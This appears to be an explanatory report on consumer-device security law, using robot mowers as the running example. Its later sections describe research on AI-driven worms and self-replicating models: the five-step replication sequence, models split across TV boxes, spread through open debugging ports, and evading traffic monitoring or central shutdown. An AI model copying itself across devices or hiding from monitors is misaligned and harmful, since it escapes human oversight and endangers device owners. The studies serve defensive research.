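Few buyers can tell whether a robot mower has a separate safety chip, so a maker that leaves it out can charge less and lose few sales. Legislators pass product laws partly to make such omissions less profitable. These laws set conditions that a product must meet before it can be sold. After something has gone wrong, they let authorities order a recall or fine the maker, and they let injured people claim compensation. Because the laws act on people, they cannot stop a hijacked mower that is already driving at someone.

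### Can a law be an independent layer?

Under AIChE's definition, an independent protection layer must be able to prevent an accident by itself. No statute can do that, but a statute can improve the other layers. Suppose a mower's check on who may send commands fails 10% of the time, and a ban on shared passwords makes the company build one that fails 2% of the time. An analyst who then added "regulation" as a further layer would count the ban's benefit twice, because the 2% figure already includes it.

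The law is partly independent of the technology, so an intruder who controls both the mower and the maker's cloud service still can't cancel a recall order. But the authorities get most of their information from the maker, a dependence that Volkswagen exploited for years. If the maker goes bankrupt, the updates, the cloud service and the money for compensation can all end at once. And if every brand follows the same official standard, a mistake in the standard affects every brand's mowers.

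Fines deter a company only if it thinks a fine is likely enough. If leaving out a safeguard saves a maker €2 million and the maximum fine is €15 million, including the safeguard makes financial sense only when the chance of that fine exceeds 2/15, or about 13%.

### The European Union's timetable

The EU has the most extensive rules, and they take effect in stages. These dates include the changes made in July 2026.

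| Rules | When they cover a mower | Main duty | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio-equipment security rules | Since 1 August 2025 | Protect networks and personal data | Set by each country |
| Cyber Resilience Act, reporting | Since 11 September 2026 | Report exploited flaws and severe incidents | €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Product Liability Directive | If first supplied in the EU after 9 December 2026 | Compensate people whom a defect injures | No fine, but no cap on compensation |
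| Machinery Regulation | From 20 January 2027 | Keep the machine physically safe, even if someone tampers with it | Set by each country |
| Cyber Resilience Act, main duties | From 11 December 2027 | Secure design, updates and support | As for reporting |
| AI requirements for machinery | By 2 August 2028 | The Commission has still to set them | Set by each country |

The radio-equipment rules already set cybersecurity requirements for any new mower with Wi-Fi or a mobile connection, though these don't directly concern the blades. The mower must not harm the network or misuse its resources, as a mower in a botnet would, and it must protect personal data. Devices that can transfer money must also guard against fraud.

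**The Cyber Resilience Act** is much broader, covering almost any hardware or software that connects to a device or network, except in fields with their own rules, such as medical devices and cars (official text, EUR-Lex). Mondaq's *The EU Cyber Resilience Act's Vulnerability And Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026) explains that a product includes its companion app and any cloud service from the maker that the product needs for one of its functions. Yarbo's robot, phone app and message broker would therefore be one product. Small companies and companies outside the EU have to comply too.

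The reporting duty also covers mowers already in gardens. A maker that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability has 24 hours to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available. Help Net Security's *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities* (2026) describes the EU cybersecurity agency's portal for these reports. The maker files once, with one country's incident response team, which alerts its counterparts wherever the product is on sale. The maker must also inform affected users, and if it is slow to do so, the response team may tell them itself.

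The act counts a flaw as exploited only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it without the owner's permission, which narrows the reporting duty considerably. CISA knew of no public exploitation of the Yarbo flaws in June, so the company would probably not have had to report them as exploited vulnerabilities even if Makris had published his findings after September.

The act's main duties, which apply from December 2027, would have caught the flaws earlier because they ban the sale of products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. A maker must also provide security updates for as long as people can be expected to use the product, and for at least five years unless the product's expected life is shorter. A maker whose mowers normally last ten years should therefore support them for longer than five. Before paying, buyers must be able to see the month and year when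 support ends.

Makers of most products may check their own compliance. Smart locks and security cameras are on a list of "important" products that face stricter assessment. Robot mowers are not on the list, even though a hijacked mower can do more bodily harm than a hijacked camera.

### Machines that learn

The Machinery Regulation covers the blades. It was originally due to apply from 14 January 2027, but the date was corrected to 20 January, according to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy. A Northern Ireland Assembly paper also gives 20 January as the date following the 2026 amendment. National governments have until 20 October 2026 to notify the European Commission of their penalties for breaches.

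The regulation requires control systems to withstand foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard. Machines whose behaviour evolves must not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. The last two requirements closely resemble a safety envelope and the ability to correct a device, which oversight requires.

The law also requires that autonomous machines can be supervised. *The new machinery regulation is published*, from the European farm-machinery association CEMA, explains that an autonomous mobile machine must send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop and restart it. HMS Networks, which sells industrial networking equipment, traces this requirement to section 3.2.4 of Annex III. The regulation allows remote restarting only when the supervisor can see the working area, directly or indirectly, and the protective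 devices are working, which should reduce the risk of restarting a mower remotely.

CEMA's *Request for postponement of the application of cybersecurity provisions* (2026) is a joint appeal from manufacturers' industry bodies for more time to meet the Machinery Regulation's cybersecurity requirements. IBF Solutions reports that they wanted to wait until 11 December 2027, when the Cyber Resilience Act's main duties begin. Their complaint was fair, since the technical standard for protection against tampering was late. But the July 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which also changed the Machinery Regulation, did not include this delay.

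That amendment, published on EUR-Lex, postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It also exempted machinery from most of the AI Act. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

Those requirements will cover AI that is a safety component, provided the product needs an outside safety assessment. Eurogip's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* gives anti-collision devices and cameras that detect people as examples of AI that affects safety. The mower's route planner is harder to classify, because the amended definition of a safety component excludes software used solely for convenience or to optimise performance but includes software whose failure would endanger health and safety.

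Makers would have a legal reason to build an independent layer if regulators accepted that a mower's planner can't endanger anyone when a separate chip would stop the mower. But regulators shouldn't accept this too readily, because a planner that drifts towards mowing at dusk does damage without breaking any limit the chip enforces.

### Britain and the United States

Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act 2022 has applied to consumer devices since 29 April 2024. It bans universal default passwords and requires makers to publish a contact for security reports and to state how long they will provide security updates. Importers and shops have duties too. The maximum penalty is £10 million or 4% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher, plus up to £20,000 a day while a breach continues.

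The password rule bars makers from deriving a password from a serial number unless they use an accepted form of encryption or keyed hashing. The device-specific passwords that Yarbo promised could meet or break this rule, depending on how Yarbo generates them. The support rule is weaker because the act sets no minimum period for updates, so a maker can comply by promising three months of updates and stating that clearly.

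The United States has no general federal law on the security of consumer devices. California has required "reasonable" security features since 2020, including either a unique password for each device or a password that the user must change at first use. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission handles recalls of dangerous goods.

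The main federal scheme for consumers is a voluntary label, the Cyber Trust Mark. The FCC (2026), the communications regulator, says it set up the framework in March 2024 and later approved the testing company UL Solutions as lead administrator. It also conditionally approved 11 organisations to manage the label. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Looking for New Cyber Trust Mark Administrator* (2026) reports that the agency paused the programme in June 2025 over UL Solutions' links with China, and that the company withdrew that December.

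On 13 April 2026 the FCC chose the ioXt Alliance as a replacement. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) compares the planned mark to Energy Star, the American label for efficient appliances. In its announcement, the FCC (2026) said it would work with ioXt to finalise implementation, so more than two years after the label was created, buyers could not yet use it to choose a mower.

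### Which duty supports which layer

| Duty | Source | Layer it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shared default passwords | UK act, California | Proof of identity | What a valid login may do, which was the DJI Romo's problem |
| Protect commands and programs from unauthorised changes | Cyber Resilience Act | Signed commands, secure boot | Harmful changes that the maker itself approves |
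| Stay within the defined task and movement space | Machinery Regulation | Safety envelope | Harm inside that space |
| Limit harm to other devices and networks | Cyber Resilience Act, radio rules | Limits on groups, network controls | How many chargers may start in the same minute |
| Record security-related activity | Cyber Resilience Act | Monitoring | Who reads the records, and what happens if the user opts out |
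| Let a supervisor stop the machine remotely | Machinery Regulation | Means of stopping | A lost or jammed connection |
| Provide security updates | Cyber Resilience Act | Restoring trusted software | Everything after support ends |
| Compensate the injured | Product Liability Directive | All of them, through deterrence | A maker with no money |

The Cyber Resilience Act's product requirements don't name attestation, allow lists or authenticated watchdogs. A maker has to assess its product's risks and choose suitable protections, so two mowers could both comply even if one has far fewer independent layers. This flexibility is sensible in a law that covers light bulbs as well as lawn mowers, but it means a buyer can't tell from the CE mark how many protections would still work after a break-in at the maker's cloud service.

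### A neighbour's foot, two years later

Suppose a company outside the EU makes the composite mower, and an importer first supplies it in France in March 2027. The planner keeps learning in the owner's garden. In March 2029 the mower is running at dusk, fails to detect a neighbour who has come to fetch a ball, and cuts his foot. No part has broken and nobody has hacked the mower.

The neighbour can claim under the new Product Liability Directive, because the importer supplied the mower after 9 December 2026. He has to show that the mower was defective and that the defect caused his injury, but not that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. In deciding this, the court must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The directive's introduction states that a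 manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

The maker's most natural defence is that the mower was safe when it left the factory and learned the unsafe behaviour in the garden. That might have worked under the old 1985 directive, but the new one rules it out when the defect comes from software, or a missing safety update, within the manufacturer's control. A maker that can send the mower updates has that control, so it remains responsible for the planner. The maker could still argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge at the time. That argument seems weak for a camera that performs poorly in low light, and some countries may not allow it.

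Proof is harder because the neighbour has no access to what the planner learned, but a court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence and presume a defect if the maker refuses. The court can also presume a defect if the neighbour shows that one is likely and the case is so technically complex that proof would be excessively difficult. He should still act quickly because, if the planner counts as a safety system, the Machinery Regulation requires the mower to keep data on its safety-related decisions for only one year.

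The neighbour can sue the importer as well as the foreign maker. If there were no importer, the maker's authorised representative in the EU would be liable, or, if there were none, the company that stored and shipped the mower. A shop becomes liable if it can't name one of these parties within a month of being asked. The neighbour has three years to sue from when he knows of the injury, the defect and who is responsible. In most cases, the maker's liability ends ten years after the mower was first supplied.

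The owner may also be liable under ordinary national law if she was careless, for example by taping over the camera or ignoring a warning about mowing at dusk. Her carelessness would not reduce what the maker owes the neighbour. Nor would the actions of a hijacker who used a security defect to steer the mower. This matters because victims rarely find hijackers, let alone collect money from them.

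In Britain the maker would have a better chance of avoiding liability. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 still allows the defence that the defect did not exist when the maker supplied the product, and the Act was not written for software that changes later. In the United States the outcome would depend on state law.

### Enforcement so far

There is little record of enforcement, partly because much of the law is new. By early October 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty had applied for less than a month, and its design duties do not apply until the end of 2027. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) notes that national authorities will enforce both. Britain's act has been in force for over two years, but any large fine the regulator has imposed under it has attracted little attention.

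Regulators have had some success with older powers. In 2019 Iceland's authorities used the EU's alert system for dangerous products to have a children's smartwatch, the ENOX Safe-KID-One, recalled. The watch's app exchanged unencrypted data with a server that didn't require authentication, so a stranger could find a child's location or make the watch call a number of their choice. The recall shows that a security flaw alone can be enough to take a device off the market before anyone is hurt.

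An American court was less willing to act on a flaw alone. In 2017 the FTC sued D-Link, a maker of routers and cameras, over security failings, including fixed login details in its camera software and a private signing key left on a public website for six months. A judge dismissed the claim of unfair practices because the agency had not identified any consumer whose sensitive data had been accessed, but allowed the agency to amend the claim. Most of the claims that D-Link had misled customers about its security survived. In 2019 the company settled without paying a fine and agreed to a security programme and ten years of outside assessments.

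That ruling creates an awkward incentive for companies, because harm is hard to prove when their customers can't detect intrusions. A rule requiring secure design avoids this problem because the authority has to prove only the flaw.

### Where the duties run out

**Direct imports** are the most obvious gap. EU law requires machinery and radio equipment to have a responsible company inside the Union, but a buyer can order a mower or an off-brand TV box from a foreign website that lists no such company, or a fake one. About 4.6 billion low-value parcels entered the EU in 2024, roughly 12 million a day, and customs officers can open very few of them. Fines do little to deter a seller that has no European assets and can quickly reopen under another name.

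Makers that shut down are a harder problem, because even an honest one can run out of money. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, a company that is about to stop operating must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users. It doesn't have to hand over its signing key, source code or servers. When Vorwerk closed the robot vacuum maker Neato in 2023, it promised at least five more years of cloud service, but in 2025 it announced that the service would end early. Governments could require makers to pay for a successor service in advance, through insurance or a deposit. This would raise prices and burden start-ups most, although they are also the makers most likely to need a successor service.

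Support can also end while the maker is doing well. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026), the European Commission confirmed in July 2026 guidance that makers must still report exploited vulnerabilities after support ends, but no longer have to fix them. Suppose a mower comes with five years of support, and criminals start steering mowers of that model in the eighth year. The maker might have to tell the authorities within 24 hours, but could then leave the flaw unfixed. It might still fix the flaw, because it remains liable for injuries for ten years.

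Owners often can't find out when support will end. In 2024, FTC staff looked at the web pages of 184 connected products and found no information for 163 of them about how long software updates would last.

Makers apply for a voluntary label such as the Cyber Trust Mark mainly when they expect to pass. If the mark becomes common, buyers will learn something from its absence, but until then they can't tell whether an unlabelled mower failed the test or was never tested.

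### Removing malware from other people's devices

When the maker can't or won't repair a device and the owner doesn't know anything is wrong, the authorities can sometimes intervene directly. In December 2023, the FBI obtained court permission to remove malware from hundreds of privately owned routers in the United States. The malware had linked the routers into the KV Botnet, which the Chinese state group Volt Typhoon used to hide its attacks on American infrastructure. Most of the routers were Cisco and Netgear models that no longer received security updates.

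The FBI first tested its commands on the same router models, then remotely deleted the malware and blocked the routers' connections to the botnet's controllers. According to the Justice Department, the operation did not affect the routers' normal functions or collect the content of anyone's communications. The FBI told the owners afterwards, and asked internet providers to notify those it had no contact details for.

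The legal basis was a procedural rule amended in 2016, which lets one judge authorise remote searches of hacked computers in five or more federal districts. Senator Ron Wyden tried to block the amendment, objecting that a single warrant could let the government hack thousands of devices, most of which belong to victims of a crime. These owners can't contest the warrant beforehand because they learn of it only after the judge has signed it. Telling them first would be fairer, but it might warn the intruders, and some owners would never respond.

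Another objection is that a remote command may damage a device the authorities have never examined. The FBI's tests reduced this risk but did not remove it, because a router in someone's home may have unusual settings or be carrying an emergency call.

The clean-up also didn't fix the underlying weakness, so restarting a router, which reversed the FBI's blocks, left it open to reinfection. In November 2024 the security company SecurityScorecard reported that the group was rebuilding its botnet from old Cisco and Netgear routers. The operation still gained time without the makers' cooperation, which none of the product laws can do once support has ended.

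A warrant like this is easier to justify when the infected device is harming other people, investigators can identify the malware precisely, and the change is small and reversible. A mower's blades might be turning when the command arrives, as with a forced restart, so the court should also require that the mower be in its dock or have a separate safety chip that is certain to stop the motors.

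## Self-spreading AI programs as a test of the layers

The FBI could test its clean-up commands in advance because the KV Botnet's malware ran on a few known models of router. A program that worked out its own way into each unfamiliar device would be much harder to remove. In 2026 two research groups used isolated or simplified networks to test how close AI models are to spreading this way. Some of the layers described so far would have stopped the programs they tested, but others would have made no difference.

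A computer worm is malware that copies itself between machines over a network, as Mirai did. A conventional worm carries a fixed set of break-in methods. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* that patching the flaws those methods exploit has so far been enough to interrupt the spread. An AI-driven worm instead uses a language model to examine each machine, pick a method, and try another if the first fails.

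Suppose ten flaws each independently affect 20% of the devices in a town. A conventional worm that exploits one flaw can enter 20% of the devices, and none once everyone patches that flaw. A worm that could exploit any of the ten could enter 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, of the devices. Patching one flaw everywhere would reduce that only to 1 − 0.8⁹, or about 87%.

Variety between brands therefore protects less than it used to. A worm written for one maker's cameras couldn't enter another maker's mowers, but an adaptive worm can exploit a different flaw in each. Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who co-wrote the study of Mirai, notes in Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Mirai already ran on several types of chip, but a person had to adapt it to each new one. He thinks AI could take over that work without letting attackers do anything new.

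### Kimwolf, without any AI

Criminals built the Kimwolf botnet without using AI. It infected more than two million household devices, most of them Android TV boxes, which connect a television to streaming services, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* gives an earlier count of over 1.8 million. It also reports that Kimwolf briefly ranked above Google in a chart of top websites, presumably because so many infected boxes kept contacting its control servers.

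Many of the boxes shared a weakness. volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus* reports that some left the factory with an open debugging port, the Android Debug Bridge (ADB), which lets a developer control a device from another computer. These boxes accepted connections without a proper check, whereas standard Android keeps the port off until the user enables it and then prompts the user to confirm a connection.

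Home routers didn't protect many of them either. Kimwolf's operators got in through proxy services, which relay strangers' internet traffic through devices already inside the home.

### The Toronto worm

Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, published their experiment in June 2026. On the group's blog, CleverHans, they write that people in public debate had focused on the largest AI models and dismissed smaller ones, which anyone can download, as too weak to be a serious threat.

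Their worm used a downloadable model small enough to run on a single GPU, the kind of chip that does most AI computing. A program around the model divided each attack into phases, stored what the model had found, and supplied technical facts that a small model lacks. They released the worm on an isolated virtual network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and IoT devices. They had given these machines common real-world vulnerabilities.

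The worm ran for seven days without human help in each of 15 trials. On average, it identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4, or 62% of the 33-machine network. The longest chain of copies was seven generations. The paper gives the share of the network exploited as 73.8%, but 23.1 out of 33 machines is 70%. The higher figure seems to be 23.1 divided by the 31.3 vulnerabilities found.

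When the worm captured a machine with a GPU, it installed a copy of the model there. Weaker machines, including the IoT devices, ran only the attacking program and sent their queries to a captured GPU machine. A thermostat or a mower could therefore help the worm spread even though its chip is far too weak to run a language model.

The worm also used published security advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training ended. This makes slow repairs riskier. Releasing new mower firmware in stages limits the damage from a faulty update but leaves some mowers exposed for longer after the flaw is public.

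The 62% figure is a poor guide to how far such a worm would get in a real company, because the result depends on which weaknesses the researchers planted. They also deliberately left out anything that would help the worm hide, so the trials don't show how hard it would be to detect. David Lie, a Toronto professor who was not directly involved, told Scientific American that the work was a "wake-up call" for people developing countermeasures.

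### Anthropic's three experiments

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went on to ask whether a model could run on the cheap devices themselves. William Zhou and Daniel Freeman of its Frontier Red Team, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, published *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* on 12 October 2026. It concerns what they call a weight-based replicator, malware that carries a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. According to volny.centrum.cz, they divide the process into five steps:

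1. The model finds a target on the network.
2. It gains the ability to run programs there.
3. It transfers the weights and the software needed to use them.
4. It gets the model running on the new device.
5. The new copy tries to repeat the process.

Running a model on cheap hardware is possible but very slow. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* describes how the team split Gemma4-26B-A4B, a Google model with 26 billion parameters, across 15 off-brand TV boxes that cost about $55 each. Together the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a 100-word answer of about 130 tokens takes more than five minutes. The boxes shared a local network, and boxes in 15 different homes would take longer to exchange data.

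**Setting up on unfamiliar hardware** went better. Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, got itself running on eight of nine types of machine, from small Jetson boards and Apple computers to a server with a powerful AI chip. volny.centrum.cz reports that the success rate rose from 45% to between 61% and 84% when each generation of the model left notes for the next. Bailey points out that this differs from a worm that retrains its own model, which Anthropic didn't attempt.

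The spreading test ran on eight emulated Android devices in Google's cloud. The model GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other downloadable model the team tested completed the sequence unless GLM-5.2 directed it. The smaller models could ask a larger one for help but didn't do so effectively.

That success rate needs three large qualifications. Every device had an open ADB port that required no authentication, so getting in was trivial, and Anthropic calls the result an upper bound on real-world success. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because it has 744 billion parameters and takes up more than a terabyte, too much for the emulated devices to hold. It also didn't copy itself to the devices, but installed a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on each one.

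Only models too big to run on consumer devices could complete the sequence, so Anthropic hasn't shown a small model spreading by itself across such devices. Anthropic acknowledges this gap.

### How fast could it grow?

Anthropic estimates that, at the speed of the TV boxes, Qwen would need 28 to 51 hours to get running on a new device and Gemma would need 71 to 150. Tom's Hardware calculates that infecting two million devices would take about 6,300 years of work at the fastest rate, but many copies would share that work, so the total doesn't show how long the spread would take. If every copy of Gemma produced another in 71 to 150 hours and none failed, one copy would become about 131,000 in 50 to 106 days, after 17 doublings, whereas Mirai reached about half that number in less than a day.

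Since each copy of Gemma occupies 15 boxes, a botnet the size of Kimwolf, with two million hijacked devices, could hold about 133,000 copies. Anthropic estimates their combined computing power at only roughly 40 H100s, a type of GPU that data centres use by the thousand. An attacker who wanted computing power would do better to rent it or break into a single data centre. The experiments did not demonstrate such a break-in, according to The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026).

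Criminals may not put a model on every device. Bailey expects a real AI botnet to instead install a small program that takes instructions from elsewhere in the network, much as the IoT devices in Toronto did. This would avoid most of the delay.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

Anthropic made its forecast by extrapolating past improvements on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI ability. If small models keep improving at their historical rate, a model with up to 30 billion parameters would reach the ability needed for replication by the end of 2026. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic expects small weight-based replicators to follow soon after.

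Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, saw "vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's report, according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs*. Engadget notes that Anthropic filed to go public soon after publishing it. But Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp evaluates AI models, told Engadget that he would have started to worry only slightly later, around the summer of 2027. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) that the likelihood is not zero, but nobody yet knows what it is. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which tries to estimate risk from tests of AI models, also describes all of its numbers as highly uncertain.

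The forecast is plausible but limited in scope. An index of general ability only roughly predicts how well a model can copy itself, and the required level comes from a test in which every device was open. A small model could reach that level by the forecast date and still fail to copy itself onto a mower that checks who is connecting.

In November, TecnoAndroid's *Worm AI, i test mostrano malware che si adattano come un polpo* still described AI worms as experiments, with no cases in the field. Outages that month at Microsoft, an American bank and the US aviation regulator set off speculation about rogue AI. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* attributes the outages to a network-capacity problem, a software bug and a router installation.

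### Which layers would have stopped the spread?

Anthropic didn't test whether its models could overcome real-world security controls, so the eight-device trial measures how a model spreads when most of the layers are missing. The table gives the likely effect of adding each layer.

| Layer | Effect on the eight-device trial | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication on the debugging port | Blocks every step from device to device | Absent by design in the trial, and missing from some TV boxes on sale |
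| Running only signed programs | Blocks the installation of the model | The maker may sign harmful software |
| Safety envelope | None | It limits movement, not software |
| Allow list | Blocks connections between the devices | The router must also check traffic inside the home |
| Anomaly detection | Reveals the large transfers | Somebody has to respond |
| Forced restart with approved firmware | Removes the program | An open port allows reinfection |
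| Quarantine by the internet provider | Slows the spread from home to home | Devices in the same home can still infect one another |
| Legal duties | Reduce the number of open devices | Direct imports and expired support |

Authentication would have mattered most to Anthropic's result, because all eight devices had the same weakness. It would have helped less against the Toronto worm, which could look for a different weakness on each machine. The worm might still have infected a mower that had a sound login check but a flaw in its web server.

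Secure boot alone would probably have missed the spread, because the model arrived after start-up. A stricter rule that lets the device run only signed programs at any time would have stopped the fourth of Anthropic's five steps. But that rule works only if the manufacturer is honest. ChannelNews' *Google-Certified Android TV Boxes Hit By Malware As AI Worm Threat Emerges* reports that Google alleges the manufacturer Videostrong deliberately put a backdoor into its own TV boxes. The boxes passed Google's certification because they downloaded the malicious parts only after initial setup.

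The safety envelope does not prevent infection, but it can limit the harm an infected mower does. 444's *Az Anthropic szerint hónapokra lehetünk attól, hogy az AI önállóan terjedjen* (2026) reports that Anthropic names robotic mowers among the possible targets. Conventional botnet programs typically don't operate a mower's blades because nobody wrote code to control them. A model that can work out unfamiliar hardware might also work out the motor commands. Even then, a lift switch wired into the blade circuit would still stop the blades when the mower is lifted.

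Limits on single devices also would not have stopped the 15 TV boxes from running Gemma together. None of them could hold the model alone, so each would have complied with a rule that devices may run only small programs.

### What the router would see

Copying a model moves a lot of data. At 4 bits per parameter, a 9-billion-parameter model is 4.5 gigabytes. If the composite mower's limit of 50 megabytes a day applied to everything it sent, sending one copy would take 90 days. The allow list would normally block the transfer anyway, because it wouldn't include other household devices or public stores of AI models.

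A TV box is harder to monitor. Its owner expects it to download several gigabytes in an evening, so downloading a copy of the model would look much like streaming a film. Uploads of that size would be more suspicious. TechRadar's *AI model ‘self-replication’ is only months away, Anthropic says* reports that unusual traffic between machines would also expose a self-replicating program, which would have to spread more slowly to stay hidden.

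Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, which covers a separate study, cites experts who argue that moving a large model through a monitored company network would attract attention. But few people monitor their home networks, and the Toronto design needs to send only a small program to most devices.

Internet providers are in a better position to respond. They can limit an infected home to a short list of safe websites until the owner has cleaned up the device. NDTV's *Could AI Infect Your Smart TV?* cites Anthropic's figures for Mirai, where quarantine with notification cleared 92% of infections in 14 days, compared with 74% when customers weren't notified. The result may not carry over fully to self-spreading AI programs, because restarting a device removed Mirai but might not remove a model saved in permanent storage.

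If a copy of Gemma needs at least 71 hours to produce another, a provider can prevent it from spreading to other homes by quarantining the home within that time. Without quarantine, the number of copies could double two to four times in 14 days.

### Defences that need a centre

Investigators often disable a botnet by seizing the servers that control it. Google did this to the Videostrong network of more than 1.3 million boxes, although the malware remains on them and can reinstall itself. A worm whose infected machines run their own models would have no such server to seize, so detectors that look for regular messages to a command server would also fail.

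AI companies' own controls also depend on a central operator. A company can revoke a stolen account that a worm uses to reach a commercial model, but can't withdraw a model people have already downloaded. Canal says developers have no robust way to build safeguards into a downloadable model, because people can remove them.

Switching off the server that ran GLM-5.2 would have ended every trial in Anthropic's test, although Anthropic warns that a replicator would have "no centralized point to shut off". The Toronto worm ran a model on each GPU machine it captured, so it could continue after losing some of them. Its copies on weaker devices still needed to reach one of those machines, so an allow list on a mower's connections would have left the copy there without a model.

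Most of the other protections act on one device or one home, so they work even if the worm has no central control. A forced restart works on each mower separately, although the maker's server must be running to approve the firmware. Authentication and the lift switch don't need any server.

The British ban on default passwords, which Anthropic recommends as an example, also reduces the number of targets without requiring central control over the worm. However, it may not cover a debugging port that requires no password. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act will require protection against unauthorised access, but TV boxes already in people's homes will keep their open ports. Anthropic advises preparing for replicators that are "here to stay". A mower's owner can't clean up her neighbours' TV boxes, so her mower must be able to refuse their connections for as long as it is in use.
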